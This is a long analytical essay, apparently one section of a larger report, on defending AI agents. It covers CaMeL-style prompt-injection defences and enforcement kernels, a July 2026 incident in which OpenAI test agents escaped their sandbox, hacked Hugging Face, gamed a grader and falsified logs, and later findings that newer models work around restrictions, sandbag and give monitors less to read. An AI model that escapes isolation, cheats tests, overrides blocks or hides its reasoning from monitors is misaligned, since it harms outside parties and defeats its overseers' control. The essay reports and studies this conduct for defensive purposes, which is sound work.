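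Anthropic adds checks around the model for this reason. In browser tests, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 alone 3.7% of the time. When one safeguard scanned incoming text and another blocked dangerous actions, no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. That sample is small enough that the true success rate could still be a percent or two.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. A 1972 study for the US Air Force defined the reference monitor, the part of a computer system that decides whether to allow an action, and set three conditions for trusting it. It must be tamperproof, it must check every access, and it must be small enough for people to verify completely.

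The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* argues that a language model meets none of these conditions. A document can change how a model behaves, so the model isn't tamperproof, and no one can check billions of parameters the way an engineer checks a short program.

The article's case is weaker on the remaining condition, that every action passes through a check. It describes the model as a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. That danger is real, but meeting the condition depends on where engineers put the check, not on what is inside it. The language-model judges in Yang's experiment could meet it if the deployer left no way around them. They would still fail the other two conditions, which is a good reason to give the final decision to a small, ordinary program.

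### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", applies this idea to prompt injection. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one with access to tools and the other with access to untrusted text.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which in simplified form might look like this:

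```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

The planning model writes this program before anything opens the notes, so nothing in the notes can add a step. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, then runs the program line by line.

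The `reader` in the plan is a second model that reads the notes and returns the name and the address. It can't use any tools, so even if the notes mislead it, it can't send an email or delete a file. The interpreter stores the reader's answers without showing them to the planning model.

Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that separating the models, as Willison proposed, isn't enough. If someone has put a false address in the notes, the agent will follow the correct plan and still send the document to the wrong person.

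CaMeL's interpreter tags every value with capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Anything derived from a value inherits its tags. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as no more trustworthy than the notes.

Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the action and its labels against a policy, which is ordinary code that allows or denies the action. Suppose the policy lets a document go only to people who already have permission to read it. If the notes contain Bob's real address and he has permission, the email goes out. If they contain a stranger's address, the interpreter stops and can ask the user to approve the message. It also stops if Bob asked for a document he can't yet open, so a legitimate request can trigger a warning too.

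### What CaMeL costs and leaves out

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, and 629 attack test cases. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports that agents completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without a defence.

CaMeL has other drawbacks. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a competing design, found it significantly slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt. Users or their employers also have to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the system asks for approval too often, people may start approving everything without reading it. Using a smaller model for reading than for planning could save money. The reading model could also run on the user's own computer, which would keep the contents of private files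 away from the company that supplies the planning model.

Some attacks remain possible. Hostile text can make the reading model return a false summary, which the user may believe. It can also influence a choice already in the plan. If the plan is to cancel a hotel booking when a meeting has moved, a false message about the meeting can cause the cancellation. CaMeL also relies on the planning model to write a reasonable plan. If that model is misaligned, only the policies protect the user's files from its plan.

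The policies apply to one action at a time, which makes some rules hard to express. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that requires its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before finishing. No single action breaks this rule, because the agent breaks it by failing to do something.

Their extension checks the whole plan before running it. It converts the plan into a map of every path the agent could take, then uses a model checker, a tool that searches such maps for rule violations. If a plan would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, the checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planning model can add the missing step. Checking first also keeps the agent from carrying out half of a plan that will fail later. Because the map simplifies loops, the checker may reject some safe plans.

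*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the labels a stronger mathematical foundation by proving that, under its rules, changing untrusted data can't change any value labeled as trusted. CaMeL's interpreter doesn't always ensure this. Suppose a program sets a payment's status to "urgent" only if an email contains a request to do so. Without that request, the payment keeps its old status, which the interpreter may still label as trusted even though the email helped determine it.

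### CaMeL with several agents and newer models

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes another gap, which appears when one agent delegates work to others. In its example, a coordinating agent asks one agent to look up job applicants in a database and a second agent to send a summary to a colleague. Each agent uses CaMeL. The coordinator treats the summary as untrusted data but includes it in its message to the second agent, which treats the whole message as an instruction from its user. An instruction planted in the database can therefore make the second agent send the applicants' details to an outsider.

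Multi-CaMeL makes agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, much as programmers do to prevent SQL injection. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instructions. The evaluation split each AgentDojo agent's tools among several specialised agents and ran 949 attack cases with each model and each defence.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
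|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL crossed from one agent to another in the way just described. But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so the results show the benefit of fixing the plan in advance and provide little evidence about the labels. They also warn that the zero for GPT-5.5 does not mean it is immune, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model included.

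Usefulness fell more than in the original AgentDojo results. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for a missing file. Sometimes a specialised agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the coordinator treated it as the data requested. A stronger planning model can anticipate more of these problems, which may be why it loses less performance.

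### Two designs for agents at work

CaMeL limits what hostile text can do to an agent. Two designs from 2026 aim to restrict an agent's actions whatever causes it to behave badly, including its training.

Tallam proposes an architecture for companies whose agents read and change business records. One of its five parts, the "reasoning plane", decides whether an agent may act, and the company's existing network, identity, device and data controls enforce the decision. The reasoning plane keeps a record of what the agent has done, so it can stop an agent from emailing an outsider after reading a confidential file, even if each action is allowed separately. When one agent delegates to another, the second receives only powers that everyone above it in the chain also has.

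The design also bases approval on an action's effect rather than on a particular tool or amount. A customer-service agent that needs approval to give away money needs it for a series of small credits as well as for a large refund. This would cover the first section's example, where a $200 limit did not stop a thousand mistaken refunds of $199.

Tallam built the part that makes decisions and tested it with simulated agents and controls. It calculated the correct powers for all 5,000 delegation chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate powers that the delegator didn't have. Average decision times ranged from about 5 to 15 millionths of a second, which is negligible because an agent's action takes a tenth of a second or more. In another test, the basic log failed to reveal 11.8% of deletions, all at the end of the log, which confirmed a known weakness. Tallam fixed this by regularly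 recording the latest entry.

These tests show that the program follows its specification, but not how well the architecture protects a real company, because Tallam did not connect it to a working agent or run it on AgentDojo. Tallam argues mainly from worked examples that it blocks seven kinds of threat. The architecture would also need agent software that lets an outside program inspect a plan before the agent starts, which little current software does.

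The other design is narrower and its builders have tested it more fully. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, describe a small program that authorises an agent's actions and has four properties:

- it runs separately from the agent, which can't change it;
- the agent has no other route to consequential actions;
- if the kernel fails, the agent stops;
- every approval goes into a signed log that outsiders can check.

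The first two properties closely match the reference monitor's tamperproof and always-invoked conditions. Many competing products run inside the agent's own software, where a compromised agent may be able to skip or replace the check.

Dobrin and Chmiel tested the kernel on a copy of a production system that improves itself by modifying its own components. They added an attacker that tried to rewrite the parts responsible for safety. Of 1,000 attempted modifications, the kernel blocked all 704 that targeted those parts and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the kill switch on, it blocked another 300, including 91 harmless ones. A separate series of 6,240 attacks on the authorisation process also failed.

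The designers of the kernel also designed the attacks, and no outside team has yet tried to break it. They assumed that the attacker couldn't obtain the operator's signing key. They tested whether the kernel permitted changes, but not whether the permitted changes took effect.

The paper also includes two computer-checked proofs that the agent can't proceed when the kernel is unavailable. One covers a mathematical model of the checks, and the other covers a single function in the actual code. That function has only twelve possible combinations of inputs and decides whether to immediately refuse a request when the kernel has been failing. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the code that evaluates policies and verifies signatures but did not prove it correct. The kernel therefore only partly meets the third of the 1972 conditions, complete verification.

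### Should enforcement come first?

The Next Web concludes that alignment is "the wrong layer" for the questions that regulators and auditors ask. Even a perfectly aligned model can't show who used it, on which data and under whose rules, whereas a control outside the model can record all of this. The prompt-injection results add a security argument, since an outside check can still work when the model follows hostile instructions in the text it reads. Both arguments support building enforcement into any agent with significant powers, but they don't show that enforcement can replace alignment, which the article also calls necessary.

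One difficulty is that somebody has to write the policies. An enforcement program applies bad rules as well as good ones, and in Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel an empty set of rules for a path allows everything on that path. Later attempts to turn legal duties into runtime checks show that the rules also have to cover much more than security. Tallam acknowledges that no existing policy language can express everything the five-plane design needs. Control depends on both the policy and the program that enforces it, so a better policy is worth more when agents can't avoid the check.

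Permitted actions can also do harm. If a clinic restricts its agent to the correct patient's file, the agent can still leave an allergy out of its summary. Tallam says that the five-plane design does not improve an agent's judgement or accuracy. A better model or a doctor who checks the summary would help here, but a stricter permission would not.

Tight limits also make agents less useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper that recommends accepting this loss and building agents that can't solve arbitrary tasks. The alternative is to give an agent more freedom as its model improves.

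A rough calculation shows when each choice makes sense. Suppose a completed task is worth $10 and CaMeL prevents the agent from completing 7 tasks in 100, an average loss of 70 cents per task. Suppose also that one task in 1,000 contains a planted instruction and that CaMeL would stop every attack. If the model without CaMeL follows planted instructions 3.77% of the time, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's tests, CaMeL is worth using only if a successful attack would cost more than about $19,000. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, the threshold rises to about $330,000.

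Better training can therefore justify more freedom for an agent that compares restaurant menus, but an agent that can move a company's money may still need strict limits. Agents that can do less damage would also need strict limits if attackers targeted them more often or found better attacks than those in the tests.

Before giving a model more freedom, a deployer also needs confidence in the evidence that it has improved. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of more than 1,800 scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says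 makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A deployer that removed the sandbox because of the 3.1% figure would be relying on the model to behave equally well when it didn't suspect a test.

By the first section's test, model training and restrictions on actions look like substitutes against prompt injection. Adding CaMeL to each agent prevented 35.6 successful attacks per 100 with GPT-4.1, but only 1.5 with Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. The comparison is imperfect because these models differ in ability as well as in safety training, and the weakest of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, also had a low attack rate. CaMeL was less necessary for the strongest models, and it also reduced their usefulness less.

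## The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's test agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a test. No human told them to attack anyone, and unlike the attacks in the previous section, this one didn't begin with hostile text from an outsider. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

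The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs such tests to find out how much damage it could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the public one.

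### From May to July 2026

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. But agents often need to install software, so the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Artifactory could connect to the internet to fetch packages, and many sandboxes shared a login for it.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. On 12 May another agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it was missing. Agents that came across such notes added their own, and they came to use Artifactory as a message board.

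By 26 May, agents had found a way to access the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents continued for another week, until their heavy use of Artifactory took it offline on 4 July.

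This time the responders found the administrator-level break-in. They rebuilt Artifactory, closed the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw and started a new message board. The next day they took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, which gave them a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the others.

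The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion, and its staff cut the agents off on 13 July. Hugging Face could have detected it sooner. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, several security tools picked up signs of the attack while it was happening, but nobody rated the alerts as serious enough or put them together in time.

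On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The company did not yet know whose system it was. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered that its agents were connected to the Hugging Face attack only because they had also attacked its own systems. On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity on those systems led staff to start shutting down the ExploitGym runs. The next day, they found credentials that the agents had taken from Hugging Face, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

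The agents did less damage than their level of access would suggest. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets. All five appeared to concern ExploitGym or a similar test, CyberGym.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

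Many of the agents had a task they couldn't solve. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of them may be solvable but very hard, though METR cites an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's programs are impossible to attack in the intended way.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the programs. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which describes a further check on whether an agent used the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to fool the grader, and many joined the attack on Hugging Face hoping to learn how the grader worked.

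METR used AI models to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Hugging Face had inferred a simpler motive, to steal the answers.

OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include the extra check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated. They gained nothing from the attack. A check against cheating that OpenAI wasn't running gave the agents a reason to break through their isolation. This comes close to interference as defined in the first section, where one safeguard makes another worse.

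The agents also influenced one another. Over 90% of those already active on the board joined the attack, although many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One agent hesitated over causing "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. Multi-CaMeL, described in the previous section, is meant to prevent a similar mistake.

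Some agents refused, and a few left the board after writing that the activity was clearly unethical. In another exchange, an agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, even though the agents were already working from the application they had hacked. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six whose reasoning raised the possibility.

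### How the safeguards failed

OpenAI's training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original through the testing tool, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no button for doing so. It took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and was rewarded again.

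OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that such probing had become more common as training went on, and that the most serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to persist and collaborate, which are useful traits when an agent has a solvable task and an approved way to communicate. It thinks the collaboration training led the agents to use improvised message boards.

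Weak isolation probably made the training worse. During part of the research model's training, agents had the message board and a route to the internet, so the model could learn to use both. When responders erased the board in July, agents running on this model created another within days. The leak in May was a shared failure because it gave agents a way out and also helped produce a model more inclined to look for one.

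OpenAI had deliberately switched off its production safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, which it couldn't do with a filter that blocks hacking. But this reason doesn't apply to every safeguard. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning, the text a model produces while working on a problem, can raise an alarm without lowering the agent's score. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

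That left isolation as the main safeguard, and it depended heavily on Artifactory. By misusing this one service, agents could overcome their separation from both the internet and one another. The repairs in early July fixed particular flaws in Artifactory but left it connected to both the sandboxes and the internet.

The human response failed differently, because staff didn't act on information they had. The team that saw the message board in late May and the responders who saw it on 27 June each had a reason to stop the agents. On 5 July, the leaders of the response dealt with a server break-in without knowing that it followed nearly eight weeks of unauthorised communication. Nobody had established clearly enough who should be told when a model broke its limits, or who could stop the run.

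Stricter protection against misuse also made it harder for Hugging Face to respond to the attack, which is a more direct case of interference. Its staff wanted to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models' safety filters rejected the logs because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a model ready on their own machines before they need one, but it didn't conclude that hosted models should drop their filters.

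### OpenAI's tests after the incident

OpenAI later tested whether the missing safeguards would have helped. It built an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to break into systems outside its ExploitGym task. When the model ran with the system prompt and agent software that OpenAI uses in its products, the rate could drop to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses to test research models.

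The effect is large, unlike in the market experiment described earlier, where a written rule made no reliable difference. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show how much the wording contributed. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and reports the relative drop without the underlying rates. It doesn't name the model it tested, which may not be the main research model, because OpenAI had stopped running that one by 25 July.

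Even if the figure is right, a test of agents one at a time can't establish what would have happened in July. If participation had fallen in proportion, fewer than 7 agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. A handful could still have done harm, since a single agent found the exposed credentials. But the agents achieved much of what they did by sharing work, and a group that small might never have built a useful message board.

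OpenAI also ran its "auto-review" system on records of the incident. In this system, a second model examines risky actions before they take effect and can block them or ask the user. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested, which is good evidence that it can recognise them. Because recorded agents can't react, the test doesn't show what they would have done after being blocked, which matters because they had spent days looking for ways around obstacles.

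OpenAI's strongest claim is that the monitors it now uses on written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. METR found that they tried hard to disguise their actions from the grader but did little to disguise their reasoning.

Two things weaken the claim. OpenAI had adjusted the monitors used in its investigation to catch the behaviour seen in the incident, so a fairer test would use a kind of misconduct that the monitors' designers had not yet seen. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the monitors raise false alarms, and even a monitor that catches all misconduct is of little use if staff receive so many alerts that they start to ignore them.

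The records may be less reliable than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had falsified the record of an action. These falsifications were small tests and easy to spot, and METR saw no sign that agents had used the method to hide anything important. Still, a monitor that relies on a record of an agent's actions needs a record the agent can't change.

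An alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it. OpenAI received a real alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but let the run continue.

### Competing diagnoses

OpenAI describes the incident mainly as misaligned behaviour that safeguards were insufficient to contain. It identifies four patterns in the agents' conduct: they cheated to earn rewards, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. In the technical report, it also calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events.

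The combination was unusual, but the behaviour wasn't new. OpenAI's review found that cheating and probing increased during training, and several of its researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Impossible tasks aren't rare either, since OpenAI acknowledges that it can't ensure every problem in a large training run has a proper solution. The next incident may therefore look different but have similar causes.

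The investigation by METR and Redwood provides the best outside evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it can't establish whether training or security better explains that behaviour. The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether the planned repairs were adequate. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they also didn't examine the warnings in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

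They had unusually good access within those limits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 full transcripts, which they estimate covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board, and its researchers answered their questions. But they couldn't run the main research model themselves. They also couldn't read most of the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them.

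The investigators found errors in Sol's work and expect that they missed others. Sol tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents look better than they were. Sol had also powered some of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the cases noted in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its findings, but admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting decisions.

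Some security engineers blame more ordinary security failures. noze argues that the main lesson "is not about AI". It says the agents got so far into Hugging Face because of common configuration mistakes, including an account with much broader rights than it needed and important keys stored where a compromised program could read them. A similar argument applies to OpenAI, which relied on a shared service and a shared login to separate agents that it expected to be good at hacking. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that agents working together don't change the basic rules of security, and that limited permissions and strong isolation matter as much as ever.

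Others objected to treating the attack as routine. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told the news site Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under American anti-hacking law.

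The security explanation accounts convincingly for how the agents escaped and spread, but not for why hundreds of them attacked a company that had nothing to do with their instructions. It also understates how hard the agents were to contain. They found several flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers knew about, and when staff closed one route, the agents soon found another. Ordinary weaknesses become much more dangerous when hundreds of agents search for them continuously and share what they find.

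Better isolation or better-behaved agents could each have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Without a route to the internet through Artifactory, the agents' cheating would have stayed inside OpenAI. The flaws in Artifactory would have done no harm if the agents had stopped when their tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI needs to improve both, because it can't be sure that either will work next time.

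### The repairs and who owns them

OpenAI has organised its repairs into four areas. The technical report describes the planned changes in some detail but doesn't name a person or team responsible for any area.

| Area | Main changes | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Security of research systems | Tighter limits on internet access; two separate layers of network isolation; stronger sandboxes; regular attacks by OpenAI's own models to find weaknesses | No owner named; existing security and testing teams carry out the first assessments |
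| Monitoring | Monitors that read written reasoning during training and evaluations where strong models use tools; alerts at any hour | Safety, security and research staff receive the alerts and can stop a run |
| Alignment | Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely; training to distrust unauthorised instructions; thresholds for intervening during training | No owner named |
| Incident response | Rules on which behaviour staff must report and how severe it is; clearer authority to pause and restart work | OpenAI has yet to specify the teams and their powers |

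The clearest rule is for monitoring. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert.

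Pausing a run is expensive, so it matters who can order it. A researcher whose experiment has been running for weeks has an incentive to believe that an alert is false. In August, OpenAI still had to settle who could pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify an affected company and approve a restart. Until it does, the 30-minute rule could fail as the earlier warnings did, because several teams are involved and none is clearly in charge.

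Two bodies oversee the whole programme, but neither runs the repairs from day to day. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across OpenAI, judges whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, supervises the company's safety practices more independently.

OpenAI did pause reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, including the model that became GPT-6 Astra, and moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

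### Anthropic's report on real websites

Anthropic's agents also acted on real systems when they shouldn't have. Its report of 9 October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described unintended actions by Claude models on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most of the cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

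A model doesn't need to be among the most capable to cause trouble. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

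Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This blunt form of architectural enforcement prevents those evaluations from measuring how a model behaves on the live web, but it works even if a model would ignore a subtler restriction.

Isolation and alignment are substitutes here by the first section's test, because cutting off the internet prevents more harm when models tend to work around restrictions than when they stop at them. During training they are closer to complements, because teaching a model to respect its limits achieves less if a leaky sandbox keeps rewarding it for getting past them, as OpenAI's did in May and June. Monitoring and the authority to stop a run are complements throughout, since a better monitor would have changed little on 27 June without someone willing to act on its alert.

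## Better-behaved models that are harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Astra's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, it broke rules much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's tests, but its written reasoning gave monitors less information. These results suggest that training may interfere with monitoring.

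### How Astra's behaviour improved

In one group of tests, agents worked in realistic office software for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI deliberately gave the tasks ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. Sol caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private data, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra in 3.4%. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%.

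Those figures are for models working without OpenAI's confirmation policy, which is written instructions about when an agent must stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default. It lowered Sol's rate to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%, so it prevented 10.8 bad outcomes per 100 with Sol, the older model, and only 0.4 with Astra. Better training and the written policy are substitutes here, by the first section's test.

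OpenAI also tested how the models reacted to obstacles and temptations.

| Situation | What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has just blocked the agent's action | Trying to get the action through anyway | 5% | 0% |
| The agent meets an access error or a policy warning | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard ExploitGym task, with another flag planted outside the target | Attacking the system that holds the planted flag | 55.4% | 0% |
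| The agent finds a message board with improper instructions | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI wrote the tests of blocked actions and warnings after it finished training Astra. It designed the ExploitGym test after the July incident and says it didn't build similar traps into training. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that Astra's training carries over to new situations. Dung and Mai considered this kind of generalization a weak point of most alignment techniques.

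A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, points the other way. It gave models hard hacking exercises in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Clearer instructions made such attacks much rarer. The system card lists 60 out of 499 runs when the task didn't mention internet access, and 2 out of 500 when it more explicitly ruled it out.

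Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, so it might behave better with real targets. AISI was cautious about this explanation because other companies' models had attacked real systems after mistaking them for simulations.

### What monitors lost

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether that matches what they wanted. OpenAI measured it with a set of tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. In these tests, an agent does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the agent did. For example, the researchers may add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint affected the answer, or ask whether a piece of code cheats on its tests.

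The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

Monitors that read only the written reasoning, or both the reasoning and the actions, generally scored lower on Astra than on Sol. Monitors that saw only actions scored higher on Astra. Most of the loss came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. When it reasoned at length, much of the gap closed. The higher score for actions was only partly reassuring, because in one test Astra had tried to hide forbidden data as Sol had, but less skilfully.

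Astra can also adjust its reasoning on request, an ability OpenAI calls controllability. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following a rule about how they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.5 followed the rule 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. This worries people who design monitors, because a model that can change its reasoning for a user might also change it to hide something.

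Monitoring failed most clearly on sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. When OpenAI told the models to sandbag on a multiple-choice test and conceal it, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's cases and fewer than 11% of Astra's. Sandbagging is also hard to spot from actions, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like a mistake.

Sabotage was easier to catch. A specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught almost all of it, but OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to give it the highest priority, the level that pages the security team. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide a long chain of reasoning inside innocent text, so misconduct that requires long reasoning should still leave traces.

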